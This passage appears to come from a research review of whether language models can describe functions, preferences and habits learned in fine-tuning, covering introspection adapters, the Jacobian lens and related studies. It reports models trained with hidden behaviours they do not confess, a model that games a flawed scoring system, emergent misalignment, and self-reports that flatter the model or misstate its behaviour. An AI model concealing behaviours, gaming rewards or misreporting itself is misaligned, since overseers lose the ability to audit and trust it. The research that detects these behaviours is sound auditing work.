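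In their task, the training data gives both a city and a language for some people, such as Alice, who lives in Paris and speaks French. For others, such as Raul, who also lives in Paris, it gives only the city. The model must infer that Raul speaks French. The model is a transformer with a single attention layer. One version trains its output and value matrices separately, and the other trains their product as one matrix. The two versions can represent exactly the same solutions, and both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices inferred the missing languages.

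The difference arises because gradient descent leads the two versions to different perfect solutions. The researchers prove that each version moves towards a solution that separates right from wrong answers by a fixed margin while keeping a measure of the matrix's size small. For the single matrix, this measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the product, it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of the separate input-to-output directions that make it up.

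A tiny example shows why this matters. Let the columns stand for Alice and Raul and the rows for "Paris" and "French". Training fixes three entries at 1 and leaves Raul's score for French, *t*, free:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | *t* |

The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + *t*², which is smallest at *t* = 0. Nothing in training requires a score for Raul's French, so the cheapest choice is none. The squared nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is the squared Frobenius norm plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, which gives

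3 + *t*² + 2|*t* − 1|

This is smallest at *t* = 1, where Raul's column is identical to Alice's and a single direction accounts for the whole matrix. The model infers that Raul speaks French because treating Raul like Alice makes this quantity smaller than treating Raul as a special case does.

Training two factors favours a small nuclear norm. For a given product *w* = *uv*, the penalty (*u*² + *v*²)/2 is smallest when *u* and *v* are equal in size, and it then equals |*w*| instead of *w*². When the penalty is proportional to strength, a few strong shared directions incur a smaller penalty than many weak ones.

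The main theorem puts a lower limit on the margin by which the right language beats the wrong ones for people like Raul. If *m*₁ people per city have a known language and *m*₂ do not, the margin is at least the smaller of 1 and √(*m*₁/*m*₂). For the single matrix, the margin over other languages is exactly zero. In the researchers' experiment, one person in four had a known language, so the lower limit is √(1/3), or about 0.58. Extending the table above to one Alice and three Rauls gives the same value for *t*.

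Pretraining data contains many function names together with both their behaviour and their code. Fine-tuning introduces a new name with only its behaviour. If the easiest way to fit the new name is to reuse a direction that the model already uses for familiar functions, the name also becomes linked to a definition.

The theorem only partly explains the Gemma results, though. It covers one layer of simplified attention with a fixed pattern, trained on everything at once, whereas Gemma learned its concepts long before it saw the codename. It also describes the best solution by the nuclear norm, while gradient descent is only guaranteed to approach a point that meets the usual conditions for such a solution. Two of Wang and colleagues' own results are harder to reconcile with the theorem, because the adapters in every layer didn't generalise even though they were also products of two factors,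 while the steering vector generalised without any factors.

The same tendency toward sharing also produces false inferences. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, on invented people. The models learned real pairings of cities and languages best, but they also learned arbitrary ones, such as a link between country of residence and programming language, and applied them to new people. Filling gaps in the simplest way produces a correct definition only when the shared direction belongs to the right function.

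### Training nothing but the names

The steering vector suggests another reason for generalisation. If training can change only what enters the frozen layers, it has to find an input those layers already handle well. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, tested this restriction on logical relations by adding new tokens to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and training only their embeddings, on yes-or-no questions such as whether one token is smaller than another.

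When training included only the minimum of facts, the models mostly reproduced the balance of yes and no answers in the training data. With more varied examples, Llama averaged 65 percent accuracy across all tests, compared with 49 percent for a model that answers in the same proportions as the training data. Mistral averaged 60 percent.

In one test, training included neighbouring pairs in a chain of ten tokens, and the models then had to compare tokens further apart. Llama was more accurate on distant pairs, scoring 61 percent for tokens two steps apart and 90 percent for tokens nine steps apart. Distant pairs should have been harder if it had worked out the answer by stepping along the chain. Llama's results are what we would expect if training had given each token a rough position on a scale, so that only close neighbours are hard to tell apart. People also find it easier to compare numbers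 that are further apart.

The embeddings fit this account. Projected onto two dimensions, they lie in order along a curve, much like Llama's embeddings for ordinary numbers. Training apparently placed the new tokens on something like the model's existing number scale, and the frozen layers could then compare them. In the published version of the study, Shaki and colleagues conclude that the core of the reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers. Once the tokens have positions on a scale, the model can compare pairs that never appeared in training without any further steps.

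The evidence for multi-step inference is weaker than this suggests. The varied training data for this test also included the pairs in reverse order, with the answer "no", so the model had seen distant tokens together, though never in the order the test used. Llama also did much worse when the roles were swapped. After training on the forward order, it correctly rejected only 12 percent of reversed neighbours, but 97 percent of the most distant reversed pairs.

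The ordered curve also appears only after averaging the embeddings from ten training runs. The averaged embeddings worked about as well as the individual ones, with accuracy changing by about one percentage point for Llama and two for Mistral. This is what we would expect if each embedding combined a useful part shared across runs with a random leftover. If the leftover is three times as long as the useful part, a single vector has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with the useful direction. Averaging ten vectors shrinks the leftover by a factor of √10 and raises the similarity to 0.73. If the runs had found unrelated solutions, their average would probably have failed. An easy test of whether the same holds for functions would be to average Gemma's five vectors for 3*x* + 2 and add the result at the codename.

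### What a sufficient vector shows about storage

When one vector is enough for Gemma to compute 3*x* + 2 and describe it, the frozen weights must already have contained everything else needed for both tasks. The vector selects a function that the model could already handle, much as a shelf number locates a book in one particular library without containing any of its text. The same vector would not select that function in a model with different weights.

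A search of the new parameters for a stored definition, such as a compressed form of "multiply by three, then add two", would probably fail even though the model can write that definition. Very different vectors work for the same function, which also suggests that the parameters don't store a definition. Any similarity between the vectors is in their effect on the later layers.

The state that the vector produces later in the model need not be a compact definition either. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how Gemma 2 9B picks up an unexpected "+1" from examples in a prompt, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. Several attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, each contributed part of the function. One raised the score of the next number up, another lowered the score of the number below, and a third favoured all larger digits. The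 heads added one only in combination. When the researchers disabled six of them, accuracy fell from 86 percent to zero and the model went back to ordinary addition.

These heads act late and directly on the answer, so a model could use them to compute "+1" without being able to define the function. However, the examples were in the prompt, and nobody has shown that a fine-tuned model uses the same heads.

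It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices, their main input and output directions, before and after training. LoRA introduced strong new directions unlike any in the original matrix, called "intruder dimensions", while full fine-tuning did not. An addition along one line might therefore be typical of adapters and not of fine-tuning in general. Dai and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning memorised facts much faster than LoRA, but the model didn't consistently become better or quicker at using them.

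Even a rank-1 adapter doesn't always reduce to a fixed vector. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), rank-1 training of Qwen 2.5 32B recovered 73 to 90 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning on reasoning problems. But steering with the adapters' directions gave inconclusive results. It had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal activation size, and the model then kept interrupting itself with "Wait". Each adapter could add only one direction, so the gain probably depended on when and how strongly each adapter added its direction, or on how adapters in different layers worked together. Learning a table of 19 codenames also requires this kind of selectivity.

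The Gemma results suggest a possible mechanism for GPT-3.5 but are not direct evidence of it. For a closer test, researchers could fully fine-tune an open model on all 19 functions, then copy its codename activations into the original model. If the original model could then produce the functions' outputs but not their definitions, the definitions would have to depend on something else that full fine-tuning changed.

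## Learned preferences and habits that models can or cannot describe

A preference is also a function from situations to choices, often called a policy, and a model can learn one from examples of choices just as it learns `f` from examples of outputs. Suppose every training example offers a small sure reward or an even chance of a large one, and the correct reply is always the gamble. The policy is latent because the examples give only its values and never describe it. Asking the model to define this function means asking about the model itself, for example how risk-seeking it is.

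In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices and then asked them to describe themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that described its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking". The team also trained models to write insecure code, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that such a model can state "The code I write is insecure".

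These descriptions carry much less information than `x // 3`, since a model that picks between "risky" and "safe" at random is right half the time. But the task is harder in another way, because a chat model has already learned to describe itself, mostly as helpful and careful, while a codename like "rkadzu" means nothing before fine-tuning.

A model's self-descriptions can also track its behavior through several rounds of training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both kinds of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers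 or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage, they scored the models' replies for harmfulness and had the models rate themselves between opposites such as "harmless" and "harmful", both on scales from 0 to 1.

| Training so far | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
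| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Over all 15 versions of the models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.79. The trivia result could have another explanation, since a model that has learned to answer questions wrongly might also answer wrongly when asked whether it is harmless. This can't fully explain the result, because the replies themselves became harmful. The models trained on insecure code also rated themselves worse without having practised false answers, though their ratings changed less.

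The repaired trivia models are more worrying. Their self-ratings went 83 percent of the way back to the original level, while their harmfulness went only 44 percent of the way. The harmfulness score is a stricter measure because it counts the worst of ten replies to each prompt, but anyone relying on the self-ratings would still have thought these models were nearly back to normal.

### Preferences with numerical weights

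The closest parallel to the Functions task comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each decision-maker had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The value of an option *o* was

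V(*o*) = ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + … + ω₅*o*₅

where *o*ᵢ is the option's normalised score on attribute *i* and ωᵢ is the weight. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 60 and ceiling height a weight of −30, and ignore the other three attributes. A condo that scores 0.9 and 0.8 is worth 54 − 24 = 30, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.1 is worth 30 − 3 = 27, so Macbeth takes the first.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each trained on 5,000 choices, 50 by each decision-maker, and never saw the preference weights behind them. The name of one decision-maker, Macbeth, works much like a codename, except that the model also knows it from Shakespeare. That knowledge shouldn't help the model describe Macbeth's preferences, because the weights were random and he was as likely to want a cramped condo as a large one.

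A model may not learn exactly the attribute weights that generated its training data, so Plunkett and colleagues measured what it had learned. They gave it 50 new choices per decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights from its choices. Then, in separate conversations, they asked it to imagine making such a decision and report only how heavily it weighed each attribute, so it couldn't infer its preferences from its earlier choices.

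| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and weights the choices followed | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the choices followed and weights the model reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the model before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, with reports after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is the main control. The untrained models did worse than the trained ones, which suggests that the trained models were not just guessing from common sense.

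A correlation of 0.54 is less precise than it may sound. Imagine a model that can report only whether Macbeth likes or dislikes each attribute, always with the same strength. Weights spread evenly between −100 and 100 have an average size of 50 and a standard deviation of 57.7, so a model that got every like and dislike right would reach a correlation of 50/57.7, or about 0.87. If it got the sign right with probability *p*, whatever the size of the weight, the correlation would be

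*r* ≈ 0.87 × (2*p* − 1)

which gives 0.54 when *p* is about 0.81. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the models could report how strong a preference was. GPT-3.5 may have had the same trouble with *x* + 5.

The choices also don't determine the overall size of the weights. If Macbeth's weights all doubled, every choice would stay the same, so the model couldn't learn from any amount of training data whether the largest weight was 45 or 90. Some of the error in the reports could come from this.

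To give the models practice in reporting, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned them on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, so the gain in the last row of the table can't come from memorised answers. The practice also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. We would expect this if the models already had the information but were bad at putting it into words. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to use a scale from −100 to 100.

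Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Training on choices might, as a side effect, have disposed the models to report the right weights without introspecting. This is the two-state hypothesis, which neither these correlations nor the scores on the Functions task can rule out.

### One faculty or many concepts

If models can describe their attitude to risk, their code and their taste in condos, they might have a general ability to observe themselves, or each description might come from a separate concept. Bozoukov and colleagues looked for evidence inside models that had learned one of three behaviours from the work of Betley and colleagues. These were making risky choices, writing insecure code, and playing a word game in which the model tries to get a user to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it or revealing the aim.

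They trained a rank-1 adapter in a single layer for each behaviour and compared it with much larger adapters in every layer. They also tried replacing the small adapter with one fixed vector, either extracted from the adapter's effects or trained directly. The table gives the share of answers that counted as correct self-description.

| Behaviour | Rank-1 adapter, one layer | Large adapters, all layers | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
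|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The scores fall as the behaviour gets more complicated, but the rows are only loosely comparable because each behaviour had a different base model and the questions were not equally hard. One question about code, "Do you write secure or insecure code?", had two possible answers, while one about the game asked the model to pick its secret word from a list of ten.

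Within each row, one vector does about as well as the small adapter, as Wang and colleagues found for functions.

To see whether the behaviours had anything in common, Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model separately on risk and on insecure code. The cosine similarities between the risk vectors and the code vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Removing the part of a risk vector that pointed along a code vector barely changed self-description on risk, which stayed at 0.92 or above. When they used a risk vector and asked about code, only 18 to 22 percent of the answers counted as self-aware. When they used a code vector and asked about risk, about 11 percent did. They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain and that models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas".

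That conclusion goes further than the tests allow, because a model with a general ability to put its active dispositions into words would produce the same three results. That ability would be part of the frozen weights, and each vector would supply only a disposition to describe. We would therefore not expect the risk vector and the code vector to resemble each other. Removing one from the other would have no effect, and a model with the risk vector would have nothing to report about its code. The results show that what training adds is specific to the behaviour, but they leave open whether the model uses a general ability to describe it.

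The low similarities are also weak evidence because even vectors for the same function can be dissimilar, as Gemma's were.

Others have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of experiment. A steering vector can produce both risky choices and a correct self-description, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign that the description comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. This mechanism would be similar to the one that sometimes lets models notice that a researcher has added a concept to their activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* says only that the two may be related.

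But a vector for "risk" could do all this without any introspection. It could make the model favour gambles and also make words like "risk-seeking" more likely in conversations about lotteries, because both involve the concept of risk. Gemma's vector for 3*x* + 2 worked the same way, and Gemma didn't have to observe itself to describe a function called `f`. The shared concept is the simpler explanation of the vector results, and it covers both functions and preferences.

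### Behaviour that models describe badly

Models are much better at describing a single narrow preference learned through fine-tuning than their ordinary behaviour, which comes from the whole of their training. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do certain things, then compared the predictions with measurements. The nine tests covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules while using tools, and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The twelve models included versions of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning.

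The test of giving in to users treated each exam subject as a separate condition, so a good self-report would have identified the subjects in which the model gave in most often. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject. Across all tests and models, the correlation between predicted and measured rates averaged 0.04.

Part of the problem could be that a short description of a test gives the model too little information. When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when they showed the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when they predicted a model's behaviour from the average of other models' answers about themselves. The models could evidently predict something about how AI systems behave, but little about how they differed from one another. Asking about "you" mainly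 made the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviour, the rates that models predicted for themselves were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their predictions for AI agents in general.

A low correlation would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would have nothing specific to itself to know. In the test of which exam subjects a model finds hard, only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the model. In the tests of rule-breaking with tools, up to 97 percent was, and the models did no better.

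These results are consistent with those on fine-tuned preferences. A taste for gambling is a single concept with many words for it, so a vector that activates the concept also makes those words available to the model. But there is no familiar concept for giving in to users more often on law than on astronomy. That pattern may come from many small causes, such as the model's confidence in its facts on each subject, which can produce the behaviour without anything in the model representing the pattern as a whole.

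### Training one adapter to report many habits

Sometimes a model has a definite learned habit but doesn't mention it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested whether extra training could get models to describe such habits. They fine-tuned hundreds of versions of one base model, each with a habit they had chosen, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. They then trained a single LoRA adapter, the introspection adapter, that they could add to any of these versions to make it describe its habit.

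If *M* is the base model, Δᵢ the change that gave version *i* its habit, *b*ᵢ a description of that habit and *A* the introspection adapter, the first stage of training minimises the average over all versions of

−log P(*b*ᵢ | question; *M* + Δᵢ + *A*)

The questions were general, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. Since *A* and the questions were the same for every version, information about which habit to report could only come from Δᵢ. A second stage trained the adapter to make accurate reports more likely than false ones.

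The adapter worked on many habits that it had not been trained on. AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as quietly promoting one country's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI agent that could use the adapter to question these models identified the hidden behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool. The agent had ten guesses for each model and succeeded if any of them was correct.

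A much smaller intervention also helped. Adding one trained vector at one layer of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved about 69 percent of what the full adapter did. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the adapter mostly draws out information the model already has in an accessible form. The same small addition helped models describe many unrelated habits, which is better evidence that these descriptions share something general than any comparison between vectors for risk and code. The shared element might be only a tendency to describe oneself in specific terms instead of repeating that one is a helpful assistant.

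Shenoy and colleagues examined the activations of a model that had learned to add a caution label, with imaginary hazards and protective gear, to every sentence. They listed about 1,650 tokens related to this habit and used the logit lens to see in which layers the activations pointed towards them. Without the introspection adapter, such tokens ranked highly in some middle layers while the model answered a question about itself, but they faded before the last layers and the model didn't mention the habit. With the adapter, the signal was stronger and lasted to the last layer, and the model described the habit.

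This shows fairly directly that a model can contain information it doesn't put into words. The evidence comes from one habit, presented as representative, and the token list is long enough to include some ordinary vocabulary. Taking the same measurement in a model without the habit would show how much of the signal came from learning it. Still, the fading fits another result from the same work. Adapters placed after the middle layers worked less well, as they would if adapters had to act on the signal before it disappeared.

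The adapter brought out some kinds of information much more easily than others. One model had learned dozens of habits that all served the hidden goal of getting high scores from the flawed scoring system used in its training. It admitted to two of 52 habits without the adapter and 16 with it, but even with the adapter it never stated the goal. Models trained to answer harmful requests written in a cipher often reported that they complied too readily, but did not mention the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in the users' messages, which the models were not trained to produce.

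The adapter also worked less well for behaviours that the base model already had when the adapter was trained. For two behaviours, models gave correct reports 22 and 26 percent of the time when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning, but only 8 and 10 percent of the time when the base model already had it. Without the adapter, the rates were zero. An adapter trained on differences from a base model may be less sensitive to what all the versions have in common.

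### False reports from trained reporters

An introspection adapter learns to make the model describe the effect of Δᵢ, but it also learns which kinds of habit are common in its training examples. If it gets little information from Δᵢ, it can still produce a fluent answer based on those common habits. Shenoy and colleagues found that models without any of the habits from the adapter's training often claimed to have them. One recurring false claim was that the model discouraged people from seeking emergency medical care.

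The mix of training examples also affected the reports. Adding models with harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, to the mix lowered the average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. The audited models were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the reporter.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured how unreliable such self-reports can be. They applied the published introspection adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions five times and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. Success rates ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. One of the models that scored 1.00 worked French phrases into its English replies. The one that scored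 0.00 switched entirely to French after a trigger, and at least 99 percent of its answers confidently described some other habit.

The two perfect scores may overstate how well the method works, since both were on habits that were probably among the reporting adapter's own training examples, although Kutsyk and Zieliński couldn't confirm this. When they taught a model to insert French phrases with a larger LoRA adapter in fewer layers, the success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10, even though the habit and the training data were the same. So whether a model can describe a habit with a given reporting adapter depends on how its weights store the habit as well as on what the habit is.

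Their own method trains a new reporting adapter for each model under audit. It first computes a direction for the behaviour at several layers,

*v* = (average activation on the model's training prompts) − (average activation on neutral prompts)

with both averages taken just before the reply begins. It then trains the adapter to keep the model's activations pointing partly along *v* while the model answers general questions about itself. Another term in the training objective keeps the model from performing the behaviour instead of describing it, for example by answering in French. No example in this training describes the hidden behaviour.

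The success rate averaged 0.66 over the eight models and never fell below 0.10, compared with an average of 0.39 for the introspection adapter. Confident false reports made up 29 percent of all answers, down from 59 percent. Replacing *v* with a random direction produced no correct reports, so the content of the reports came from *v* and not from training a reporter.

In one test, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained reporters for five stages of the model as it learned to switch to French. The success rate was at most 0.08 when the model had barely acquired the habit and above 0.50 once it had mostly acquired it. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model had learned to do, not just on what the data contained.

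This method is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than its name suggests. The researchers use the training data to find the direction, then force it to stay active in the model. A correct answer shows that the model can describe the direction in English once the researchers have activated it. It doesn't show that the model could have found the direction by itself, and the model mostly hadn't done so without the adapter.

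The reports also remained unreliable about when a behaviour occurs. A report might correctly describe a switch to French but give an invented trigger, such as a user greeting the model in Spanish. This answer still counted as correct because the scoring required only the behaviour. That would be like accepting "it multiplies by three" as a description of a function that does so only for even numbers.

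### Explanations that change with the behaviour

A reporter could learn to describe its training labels instead of the model it belongs to. Blandfort and Pawar saw something similar when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so they were partly describing their earlier behaviour.

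*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found conditions under which this doesn't happen. In the main task, Qwen3 8B answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and also had to say how its answer would change without the hint. With a few examples in the prompt but no training, its explanations were right only 14 to 18 percent of the time on this task and two others. The researchers then trained it on correct explanations of its original behaviour, with a second term in the objective to keep its answers close to the original ones.

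The model's answers still changed slightly during training, so for some questions the explanation that was right for the original model was wrong for the trained one. In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its own current behaviour 79 percent of the time, even though it had been trained only on explanations of the original. On the other two tasks, moral judgements and refusals, the figures were 82 and 63 percent. Guo and colleagues call this tendency introspective coupling.

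To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, they trained another copy of Qwen on the first model's explanations. The copy matched 78.5 percent of them, while the first model matched about 88 percent of its own. Without the term that held the answers in place, the effect reversed, and the model explained its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour. Coupling persisted even when all the explanations came from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53 percent of questions, though accuracy fell to 69 percent.

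Guo and colleagues also changed the model's internal state to see whether its answer and explanation shifted together, which comparing outputs with definitions can't show. They took pairs of questions with the same hint but different behaviour, copied activations from one to the other at one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and the explanation. Across all positions, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the extra term. So after training with that term, the explanation depends on much of the same computation as the behaviour, as the one-state hypothesis proposes for functions.

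This evidence doesn't transfer directly to the Functions task. These models trained on thousands of correct explanations, while GPT-3.5 had no practice in giving definitions. The explanations also covered only single cases. A prompt that asks what would happen without the hint contains the whole question, so the model can work out its answer and report it without representing a general rule about when it follows hints. The equivalent for `f` would be giving the value of *f*(20) rather than writing `x // 3`. Each model also trained on only one task with one form of explanation, so nobody yet knows whether coupling learned on hints would help a model describe a preference or a function.

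---

*Note for the editor, not part of the section: I did not use the two Betley et al. pages (S6 and S11). The researcher's note says the tool refused that paper as not to be used or sought elsewhere, and asks you to confirm that these copies may be cited. I saw no confirmation. The section covers Betley et al. only through other papers' accounts, so its own design details, its numbers and the result on naming hidden triggers are missing. If you clear the pages, that material belongs after the second paragraph.*

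## Which internal states can reach words

The model that Shenoy and colleagues trained to write caution labels carried signs of the habit through its middle layers, but it didn't mention the habit until an adapter strengthened the signal. A model might likewise be unable to state a hidden function if it computes with the function in a form that its written answers can't draw on. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for the internal states that written answers can draw on, working mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

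### Decodable, verbalisable and spoken

A property is decodable from a state if a researcher can train a probe, usually a simple linear detector, to read the property from that state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. A representation is verbalisable if the model can readily turn it into words when a situation calls for them, even if it is now writing about something else. A representation is spoken when it drives the words the model is currently producing.

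A single prompt can't show whether the model can put an internal state into words in other contexts or only in prompts like that one. For example, after "The capital of France is", some internal direction raises the probability of "Paris". That direction could be a general representation of Paris, which the model could also use in a conversation about museums, or part of a routine that works only in sentences like this one.

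### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues' method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a change in an internal state affects what the model is likely to write from then on, averaged over many texts. Let *h*ₗ,ₜ be the residual-stream vector at layer *l* and position *t* of one text, and let *z*ₜ′ be the final layer's vector at the same or a later position *t*′. If we add a small vector δ to *h*ₗ,ₜ, the remaining layers pass the change on, and

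change in *z*ₜ′ ≈ (∂*z*ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix of slopes. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is how much the *i*th number of *z*ₜ′ changes per unit change in the *j*th number of *h*ₗ,ₜ.

The researchers computed these slopes on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, chosen to resemble pretraining data. They then averaged over the texts and over all pairs of positions with *t*′ ≥ *t*, which gives one matrix per layer:

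*J*ₗ = E[∂*z*ₜ′ / ∂*h*ₗ,ₜ]

Averaging over several texts reduces effects that depend on one context. Suppose a direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in each of three texts, but raises the score of "Paris" by 5 in one text and not at all in the other two. "Paris" gets the larger increase in that one text, but "France" has the larger average increase across all three, 2 compared with about 1.7.

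To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*ₗ and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(*h*ₗ) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ))

Here norm rescales the vector, *W*ᵤ is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting by probability produces a ranked list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

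Replacing *J*ₗ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps more reliably than the logit lens. Averaging over just ten texts was enough to outperform the logit lens. But slopes describe small changes, and an average can miss effects that a state has only in special circumstances. The ranked list is therefore a hypothesis about the state, which researchers can test by changing the state and checking how the answer changes.

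### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own lens vector at each layer, a row of *W*ᵤ*J*ₗ. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a combination of enough lens vectors could reproduce nearly any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time. Their J-space is the set of all vectors of the form

*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ, with every *a*ᵢ ≥ 0

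where the *v*ᵢ are lens vectors and *k* is usually no more than 25, roughly the number active beyond chance at one position. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest vector of this form, and the remainder is everything else. The J-space component never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in activations.

The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Abstract concepts appeared from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. After that, the lens's output became a prediction of the next token.

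One experiment found that the contents of the J-space can differ from what a probe can decode. The researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose in the lens's list, but a probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely moved. Across four such properties, real examples moved the probes by three to six standard deviations. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense strongly activated the probe for tense while "past" stayed far down the lens's list, so the model had encoded the tense without putting its name in the J-space.

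### What the model reports

The lens picks out states by their effect on words, so they must have some connection with verbal report. How much of a concept's representation matters for report is an open question. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high in the lens. When they replaced the lens vector for "Soccer" with an equally strong one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

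They then built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they took the average activation before a reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder, then scaled both to the same size. The J-space component had held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping the J-space components brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainders. The remainders' effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

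In another experiment, researchers injected a concept into the model's activations and asked the model to name it, and the result was similar. These findings fit the fading caution-label signal. Most of what a model encodes about a concept may have very little effect on what it can say about that concept.

### One representation of France, several questions

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens vector for France with the one for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia, and according to Anthropic's summary, the same change turned the currency into the yuan. If each kind of question used its own copy of "France", changing one copy would have altered only one kind of answer, so these computations evidently use the same vector.

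The full test had 192 trials, with four questions each about countries, months, animals and number words. The new item's answer became the model's first choice in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 for number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original item's lens vector had been only weakly active. The model may handle small whole numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them inside some larger workspace in a form that doesn't match the vectors for single number tokens.

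The swaps also redirected reasoning that the model never wrote out. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step factual questions produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time.

### What survives without the J-space

A model can have a shared format without using it for every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, though only some of the answers depended on it. A word on the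 lens's list may therefore play no part in what the model is doing.

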